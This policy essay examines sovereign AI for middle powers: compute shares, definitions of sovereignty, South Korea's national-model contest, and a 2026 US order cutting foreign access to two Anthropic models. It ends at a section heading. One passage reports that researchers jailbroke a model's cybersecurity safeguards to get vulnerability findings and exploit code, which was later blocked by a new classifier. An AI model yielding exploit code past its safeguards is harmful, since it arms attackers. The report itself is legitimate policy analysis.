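# Sovereign AI models in middle powers and the case for building them jointly

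## What it takes to build a frontier model, and which states have it

Sovereign AI refers to government efforts to secure AI systems that no foreign state or company can switch off. These are mostly language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. France, Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and Canada all fund their own models, as does the European Union. They worry about depending on foreign models, because a state that does so is subject to decisions made abroad. The most capable models, known as frontier models, come from companies in the United States, with Chinese companies some months behind, so those decisions would be made in Washington or Beijing.

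Critics doubt that any of these states can afford a model good enough to matter. Some advocates reply that the states should build one together. Both positions depend on how a company makes a leading model and who owns the means to do it.

### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how likely it is to choose each possible next fragment. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

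Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. This process runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months, and through it the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. The resulting model is still a poor assistant and may, for example, follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

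Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Staff write example answers for it to imitate, and human raters or other AI systems score its attempts. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so the model can be trained on a huge number of problems with no person involved.

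Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo in favour of a joint project, points out that the cost of inference rises with the number of users in each country, while training costs the same however many countries the model serves. Much of the economic case for building jointly rests on this fixed cost of training.

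Once a model exists, its developer decides who gets the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells online access, which it can later restrict or withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download the model, keep it and train it further. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source in the traditional sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Outsiders can therefore run and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Licences can also restrict use. Abecassis and colleagues note that the licence for Llama, Meta's family of open models, rules out most military uses.

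A developer can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. This is far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. But it requires a stronger model to learn from, so a developer that relies on distillation will ordinarily stay behind the one it copies.

### The inputs

AI chips are the hardest input to get. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The American company Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China has its own supplier, Huawei, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be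 less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Other countries mostly buy American-designed chips.

The chips need data centres with cooling and a great deal of electricity, and there is a clear shortage of these outside the two leading countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, added up every major AI data centre that companies and governments had publicly reported in Europe. Together they appeared to hold less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic share. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

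How soon a data centre can start running matters most in the Carnegie financial model. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is worse than a doubling of its electricity price. Germany, where projects wait longest, comes last in the ranking. If American projects slipped by a year, the United States would fall behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Several of these states are therefore short of quick permits and grid connections, which governments have the power to supply.

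Data is less of an obstacle, because most of the text that frontier developers use is public. The expensive data is material that specialists write or grade by hand. American companies commission it on a huge scale and don't share it. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that states could split the cost of producing their own.

They are also optimistic about researchers. Of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning, they count 87 who either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. That includes French scientists who left for California years ago as well as those in Paris, so the figure is a better guide to how many people might be persuaded to come home than to how many are available now. It is easier to accept that researchers matter. The memo cites Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, partly, in the memo's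 view, because it lacked a critical mass of leading scientists.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion (about 2% of US output) on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. These totals overstate what a single frontier project would need, because much of the world's AI computing capacity is not in the hands of the top frontier developers, as Epoch AI has pointed out. The cost of a single project is also more disputed.

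The newest input is AI itself. Leading companies now use their own models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction, to write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. A company can use its strongest model internally before any customer can buy it. Abecassis and colleagues expected in 2025 that once AI could match top experts at AI research, the leaders would probably pull further ahead of those who follow. Rivals can get part of the benefit by paying for agents that are on sale or running open-weight ones, but they get it later, and the seller of a closed model can cut off their access.

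### Shares of the world's computing capacity

Computing capacity (or compute) is the only one of these inputs that researchers can count country by country. The usually cited shares are those in the 2025 memo, about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. The US and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's survey of large chip clusters as of May 2025, so they are now a year and a half old. Germany, Japan and France already had marginal shares in that survey.

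Several newer estimates measure different things. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips had gone since 2022, including those that China makes for itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives a separate figure for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* groups chips by owner, regardless of location. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, measures computing capacity by data centres' electric power.

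| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Large clusters by location, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5% (EU) |
| Epoch AI | Chips by destination, 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | – |
| 何 | New capacity, first half of 2026 | 78% | – | – |
| Epoch AI | Chips by owner, end of 2025 | – | just over 5% | – |
| Europe 2031 | Electric power, 2026 | – | about 11% | about 5% |

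The 72% figure covers everything since 2022, and a larger share of the most recent deliveries went to the United States, so the step down from 75% should not be read as an American decline. China's share depends heavily on the method. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so a count in watts overstates China's share, while the count by owner leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate made up roughly a third of the country's compute through 2025. A range of 5% to 11% seems fair, and 15% now looks too high.

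Europe's share has at best held steady. Europe 2031 puts it at 5%, down from the 6 to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025, and expects it to rise briefly before falling back to slightly above 5% by 2031. It expects countries outside Europe, the United States and China to reach about 11% by the end of the decade, largely through giant projects in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, some of which may never open. In the data that Abecassis and colleagues used, the six G7 members other than the United States had a combined capacity equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100s, a common high-end chip, in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States.

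The position is harder than the percentages suggest. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they own some of the chips in Europe. New capacity also doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so if a state buys the same number of chips each quarter, its share of new capacity halves in that time.

### The leaders in December 2026

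Three American companies make the strongest models on public sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368, on an index that rates models from different years on one scale. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports how models did on 206 very hard tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, though safety filters that block some requests lowered both scores. Google's best Gemini 4 model came fifth, and no developer from outside the United States placed in the top six.

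The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. Raschka measured its lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi, with a score of 337, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

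Three months is probably the low end. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months, and a British government institute estimates four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, tune their models to questions they can see. All of these comparisons use released models, and Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

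### Middle powers

Writers on AI policy call the states outside this contest middle powers, an old term in international relations that has no settled meaning. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines it more exactly for AI, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking still gives it some say in how companies deploy their models. The twenty are the European Union, France and Germany (counted separately from the EU), Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

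The study takes its definition of a frontier model from a 2025 California law, which sets the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros) used in training. A state hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained such a model. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that neither had passed the threshold by 30 July 2026. The study lists Britain among the states without a frontier developer even though Google DeepMind is based in London, presumably because its parent company is American.

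A fixed threshold will become outdated because the leaders use more compute every year. Mistral could pass 10<sup>26</sup> and still be well behind them, yet France would no longer count as a middle power. The list also serves a study of regulation, which is why it includes Kenya and Peru. A narrower definition is more useful for considering who might build a model. Here, a middle power is a state with real economic or technical weight but no developer at the frontier.

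Abecassis and colleagues prefer the label "bridge powers" for countries that have significant talent, data and computing infrastructure but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. The label differs from "middle powers" partly in emphasis, but it also implies an argument for collaboration, because it defines states by what they could contribute to a common project.

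## What makes a model sovereign

Governments use the word "sovereign" to mean at least four things: that data stays inside the country, that nationals own the company behind the model, that the country is able to build a model, or that it is free from another state's veto. A model often meets some of these conditions but not others. A German bank can keep all its records in Frankfurt and still process them with a model that a Californian company could withdraw at any time. A start-up with only French shareholders may train all its models on rented American computers.

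Keeping data in the country is the easiest of these to achieve and gives the least protection. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localisation, a legal duty to store data domestically, from data sovereignty, which means control over the data and the systems that store and process it. A localisation law does not stop a foreign company from managing the data or a foreign government from obtaining it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad.

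Freedom from a veto is much harder to get, because no state, not even the United States, makes every input itself.

### The four pillars

Singh and Sengupta divide AI sovereignty into four pillars. The data pillar is control over the material a model learns from and works with. Compute covers chips, servers and domestic cloud services. Model autonomy is control over the models themselves, and normative alignment means that the models reflect local languages, values and cultural priorities. South Korea's experience shows why a government might care about normative alignment. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), that answer helped to start Korean work on sovereign models.

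Singh and Sengupta turn the pillars into a formula. Each pillar has a score between 0 and 1, which rises with spending, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A country's sovereignty is the weighted average

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

where D, C, M and N are the scores for data, compute, models and norms, and the weights, which add up to 1, express the government's priorities. The model score also gets a bonus proportional to D × C, because data is of little use without chips and chips are of little use without data. With a fixed budget, the government should spend until the last dollar on each pillar adds the same amount to S. It should open itself to foreign partners until the benefit of a little more openness no longer exceeds the added risk. On this view sovereignty is a matter of degree. India, for example, has footholds in data, compute and norms but weaker control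 over models.

This is more useful for guiding budgets than for measuring danger. Because it is an average, strength in one pillar makes up for weakness in another. With equal weights, a state that scores 0.9 on data, models and norms but 0.1 on compute gets 0.7, the same as a state that scores 0.7 on everything, although a single chip supplier could stop the first state from training anything. The compute score also rises with spending on chips, no matter who makes them. The risk from foreign partners is a single number that doesn't distinguish allies from rivals, and ownership isn't included.

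The formula also omits upkeep, though Singh and Sengupta discuss it at length. A model that is sovereign at release can become dependent later through updates, retraining on users' feedback and links to foreign services.

### Four questions

A plainer test of sovereignty is who can switch a model off, change it, replace it if it is lost, or stop the next version. A backup can restore lost weights, but if the weights have a serious flaw, every copy has it too, and only someone who can train an equivalent model can replace them. Control over the next version matters because a model that nobody can improve will soon be far behind the frontier.

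The answers for five hard cases are as follows.

| Case | Who can switch it off? | Who can change it? | Who can replace it? | Who can stop the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at home on American chips | Its users and the home state | The developer | The developer, while its chips last | The United States |
| Foreign open-weight model retrained at home | Its users and the home state | Anyone with a copy, within the licence | The foreign developer | The foreign developer |
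| Domestic firm with foreign shareholders | Whoever controls the firm | The firm | The firm | Controlling shareholders |
| Fully open model with published data | Each user, for their own copy | Anyone | Anyone with enough chips | Chip suppliers and funders |
| Closed foreign model in a local data centre | The foreign developer | The foreign developer | The foreign developer | The foreign developer |

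The South Korean start-up Upstage trained its model Solar Open2 on American chips. Training took two million GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, or about twelve weeks on 1,000 of them, according to the technical notes in Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*. Running the model takes only four to eight Nvidia chips of an older type. If the United States stopped all chip sales to South Korea, a Korean hospital with eight chips could keep using Solar Open2, but Upstage would struggle to train a much larger successor. Renting chips is riskier than owning them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day. Upstage has chosen Amazon as its preferred cloud provider for training future models, according to Amazon.

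Retraining a foreign open-weight model is common, and not only in middle powers. Fortune (2026) reports that the American start-up Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, built its A.X 3 models from scratch but made the A.X 4 series by training open-source models further on Korean text. Moonshot cannot switch off Composer 2, but Cursor could not rebuild Kimi without Kimi's training data. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, Cursor would need another base for its next model.

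Publishing the training data removes that problem. NAISS (2026), Sweden's national body for academic supercomputing, has committed to fully open models trained on freely available data, and Switzerland's Apertus takes the same approach. Anyone with enough chips can rebuild such a model, even if its makers disband. Someone still has to pay for the next model, though. Developers that use only freely available data also forgo the expensive specialist material that American companies commission.

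With foreign shareholders, voting power matters more than the size of the stake. A minority investor without a veto on the board can do little, but a foreign parent company, such as Google DeepMind's, can close a project or move it abroad. South Korea will soon have to set its own rule on foreign investment for a separate frontier model project that the government is planning. In October 2026, Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said in an interview that officials had not yet seriously examined whether to allow such investment (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).

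Running a foreign model in a local data centre gives lasting control only if the weights are open. With a closed model, the data stays in the country but the developer, or its government, decides whether the service continues.

### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

In 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT opened a contest for companies to build a national model. The contest led to an unusually detailed public argument about how much a sovereign model may borrow. The ministry wanted a model developed domestically from design through pretraining. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reports that it ruled out foreign models that a team had merely fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use). But the ministry's July 2025 guidelines did not explicitly require teams to build everything "from scratch", according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate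 over use of open-source components* (2026). Five teams entered the first round: Naver Cloud, NC AI, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. They showed their models on 30 December, and accusations of improper borrowing began two days later.

Upstage was the first company accused, when Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another Korean AI start-up, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the evidence was a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parts, which keep the values passing through a model within a steady range.

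Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded the next day before about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 online viewers. He said that the LayerNorm weights made up about 0.0004% of the model and that independently trained models normally have similar ones, according to DigitalToday. He also presented training logs and copies of the model saved during training. These were stronger evidence, because a team that had copied a finished model would have no record of its early training. Ko apologised on 3 January.

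Naver, which runs the country's main search portal, did use foreign weights. Its entry was the only one that handled images, video and sound as well as text. It processed images with a vision encoder, a separate network that turns pictures into numbers a language model can use, and Naver had taken this encoder, already trained, from Alibaba's Qwen models. AJP reports that the two companies' encoder weights were 99.5% similar. Naver acknowledged using the encoder but said it had comparable technology of its own and had picked a proven part for compatibility. It likened the encoder to an optic nerve that merely passes signals to the brain. Critics replied that the encoder also picks out what matters in an image, which is part of the brain's job. The encoder reportedly made up about 12% of the model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*.

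Upstage and SK Telecom also faced complaints about inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Upstage had used code from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and critics linked SK Telecom's code to DeepSeek, which is also Chinese. Both companies said such code has no effect on what a model has learned, and the licences allowed them to reuse it. LG and NC AI did not face similar scrutiny.

On 15 January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver because it had kept Alibaba's weights. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) describes the three tests that teams had to pass. The technical test allowed open-source tools but required teams to train the whole model from newly initialised weights, which have not yet learned anything. The policy test ruled out any outside licence that limited the country's control of the model. The ethical test required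 teams to be transparent and to respect open-source licences.

Naver was eliminated even though its scores were high enough to advance. It told the ministry that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Alibaba's, but the ministry disregarded this explanation because it came after the evaluation had begun, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Evaluators also marked down Upstage for failing to credit open-source models, and SK Telecom on similar grounds, but both teams advanced. NC AI was eliminated because of its score, so the round removed two teams when it should have removed one.

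It then had trouble filling the gap. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, an internet company that had failed to qualify at the start, all declined to apply for the vacant place. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports a common view in the industry that another attempt carried more risk than benefit. A start-up, Motif Technologies, took the place. For the second round, the ministry planned to grade how far each team had met the "from scratch" principle, instead of treating it as pass or fail (유, 2026, *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'*). In August it eliminated Motif despite strong results on international tests (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). Naver returned to government work in September, when the same ministry chose a Naver-led consortium over one led by SK Telecom to build a sovereign model for cybersecurity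 (The Korea Times, 2026).

The ministry's judgement of Naver is open to question. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told DigitalToday that the right to modify and run a model matters more than its origin. The answers to the four questions mostly support this view. Alibaba had released the encoder under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it, and Alibaba cannot revoke that licence for copies already released. It therefore could not have switched the encoder off or stopped Naver from changing it. Naver also said it could replace the encoder with its own.

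The ministry had a better case on the ability to build. A contest meant to teach Korean companies how to train models achieves less if they import parts that others have trained. The worry about licences also had some basis, since Alibaba already requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request permission to use a larger Qwen model. Still, the ministry was strict about an encoder that Naver could have replaced, while accepting a much greater dependence on American chips.

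### Sovereignty as a product

Chip and cloud companies gain from a broad and vague idea of sovereignty. Yew and colleagues studied posts about sovereignty on Nvidia's corporate blog from 2019 to 2025 and material from cloud companies and model developers. They argue that vendors have turned a political aim into a product and defined it to suit what they sell. Nvidia describes sovereign AI as a nation's capacity to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce, and business networks". A country can meet that definition with a data center full of Nvidia chips. Nvidia also offers businesses "self-sovereign AI", which it promotes partly as a way to cope with government scrutiny.

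The label does not exclude foreign customers either. In July 2026, NAVER, Nvidia and the investment company Brookfield announced that they would expand a "sovereign AI factory" in Sejong, South Korea, from 55 to 200 megawatts (NAVER, 2026). It will run on Nvidia's platform and serve American as well as Korean developers.

Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign clouds" that keep European data in Europe, but both companies are still subject to American law and can cut customers off. In 2025 Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service. That year, France's digital minister accused American cloud companies of "sovereignty-washing".

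Yew and colleagues compare these vendors to Western oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. The Iraq Petroleum Company had an Iraqi name, but two British companies, Shell and the forerunner of BP, together held 43.75% of the profits. Aramco, then American, presented its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation. When the producing states nationalised their oil, they still needed foreign expertise, because the companies had taught local workers to operate particular machines and kept most engineering and research elsewhere. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in AI training schemes built around one vendor's products. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and companies that use its model-building software commercially pay at least $4,500 a year per chip. The paper recommends that governments check whether the skills they are buying would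 be useful with another supplier's products.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Oil companies came for something the host country already had, whereas AI companies bring the technology with them. Still, incomplete sovereignty was worth a good deal to the oil-producing countries. Nationalisation left them dependent on foreign engineers, but by 1973 it had given them enough control over output to alarm Western governments.

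Defenders of partial control make the same point about AI. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) accepts that AI sovereignty has no agreed definition, but argues that the most successful countries decide layer by layer what to build at home and what to get from trusted partners. It names no such countries, so this is more an opinion than a finding.

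A stronger argument is that each kind of control is useful without the others. A state with its own chips and a copy of a model's weights can keep running the model after a foreign cut-off, such as the one the United States imposed on foreign users of two leading models in June 2026. The state may be unable to train a successor, and within months its model will be well behind the best, but its hospitals and ministries will have time to find a replacement. How much a government should pay for that time depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do.

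## The argument from loss of access

Most advocates of sovereign models start from the danger of a cut-off. Their argument has four premises:

1. The best AI models will be vital to a state's economy and defence.
2. Another state can withdraw foreign access to those models.
3. A model of the state's own would survive a cut-off and be good enough to use instead.
4. Nothing cheaper gives the same protection.

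A government that accepts all four premises should pay for a model, alone or with others. If the best models are merely convenient, though, losing access to them is not an emergency. If a domestic model would stop working in the same crisis, or is too weak to replace the foreign one, the government gets very little for its money. The fourth premise depends on the price of alternatives such as access agreements, and a government can reject it while accepting the other three.

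Until June 2026, the second premise was a guess about what the United States might do. American export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*), but that month the US government applied them to two AI models.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company considered it too dangerous to sell openly. The organisations used it to repair their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to the programme. South Korea's internet security agency was among them, and Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom reportedly joined too, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing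 Participation*.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two new models. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which went on general sale, was the same model with safeguards that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

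The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared the models could reach the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia and be used for cyberattacks.

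The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

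Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order kept little from attackers that they couldn't get from Moonshot.

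Two weeks later the government intervened again, this time before a release, asking OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. No American AI company had received such a request before, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group, which Quartz (2026) put at 20 partners. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House then cleared a wider launch, which OpenAI set for 9 July.

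The government lifted the controls on Anthropic in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming work. The company also made four commitments:

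- to give the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before release;
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing capacity for joint security research;
- to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. None of the four commitments was to preserve foreign customers' access.

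### Reactions abroad

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, added that Europe was not a security risk, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Brussels then opened talks with the White House about access, because Anthropic could no longer grant it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies that lost access to Mythos. That is probably a mistake, because the same article describes ENISA's access as still under negotiation days before the order.

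French politicians reacted most strongly. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, said AI was now infrastructure like electricity, and that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Some politicians wanted to work with other countries. President Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes several of these responses.

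Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but he said Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify".

Britain asked for an exemption. An unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and American officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely be global, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model when access was cut off, though any pilot of Fable 5 was at most three days old by then.

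The British government defines sovereignty as leverage, meaning control of a few technologies that other countries cannot do without. *Science diplomacy* (2026), published in July by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, criticised this approach. According to Computer Weekly, the report used the June restrictions as evidence that Britain cannot rely on allies.

South Korean institutions lost little in practice because they had received credentials for Mythos but had not yet begun to use it actively, Herald Business reports. The science ministry said it was calmly clarifying the facts. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) urged the country to use its position in the chip supply chain and to develop its own models. In The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI,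 Upstage chief says*, Kim Sung-hoon, whose company sells AI and so has a commercial interest in the matter, called AI "a strategic national asset".

### Two readings of the episode

On one reading, the events of June showed that Washington can cut off its allies whenever it wants. It did so with a single letter, with no exception for Britain, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told the House of Lords that "it will happen again".

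Another peer in the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saw "no sinister or hidden agenda". In this peer's view, the United States found a security flaw, acted fast with the legislation it had, and hurt its allies by accident. Considerable evidence supports this view. American companies also lost access to the models, everyone could still use older ones, and Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks.

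The order was also hard to sustain. Foreign nationals do much of the research at American AI companies, so keeping the controls would have been like telling Anthropic to stop developing models, as RAND Europe analyst Shamir (2026) argued in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. On 19 June, Shamir correctly predicted that access would probably return.

However, the directive named foreign nationals, and Americans lost access as a side effect, so "accident" is not quite the right word. The wording may still have an innocent explanation, which Shamir considers plausible. Export-control law governs transfers to foreigners, so officials who wanted Fable 5 off the market altogether, and had no other quick way to do it, would have had to write the order that way.

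The order may also have been political retribution, a possibility Albergotti (2026) raised on the night it was issued, in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist.

The motive hardly matters for the second premise, since foreign users lost the models either way. It matters more for predicting how long the next cut-off would last, and the more charitable reading may be too optimistic about that. American customers wanted Fable 5 back as much as foreign ones did. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, the heads of Nvidia and Adobe pressed the administration to restore it. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic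 could not check nationality. Greenberg Traurig already advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. If AI companies learn to do this reliably, the government could cut off foreigners alone, and much of the domestic pressure to restore access would disappear.

Access has also remained uneven without any new order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September but declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test it beforehand, although similar American organisations had it, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September but did not have the newer version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A foreign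 government's access therefore depends on the company's decisions as well as Washington's.

The premise that access can be withdrawn is therefore true. It is much harder to judge how often this will happen from one order and one request, both short-lived. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie article written with Phillips-Robins and Tawil, argues that the risk depends on how the technology develops. It argues that if progress speeds up and the best models pull far ahead of cheap alternatives, American security agencies would probably push for much tighter limits, perhaps with a separate tier of access for allied governments. If open models keep up, the United States would have less to withhold.

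### How much the best models matter

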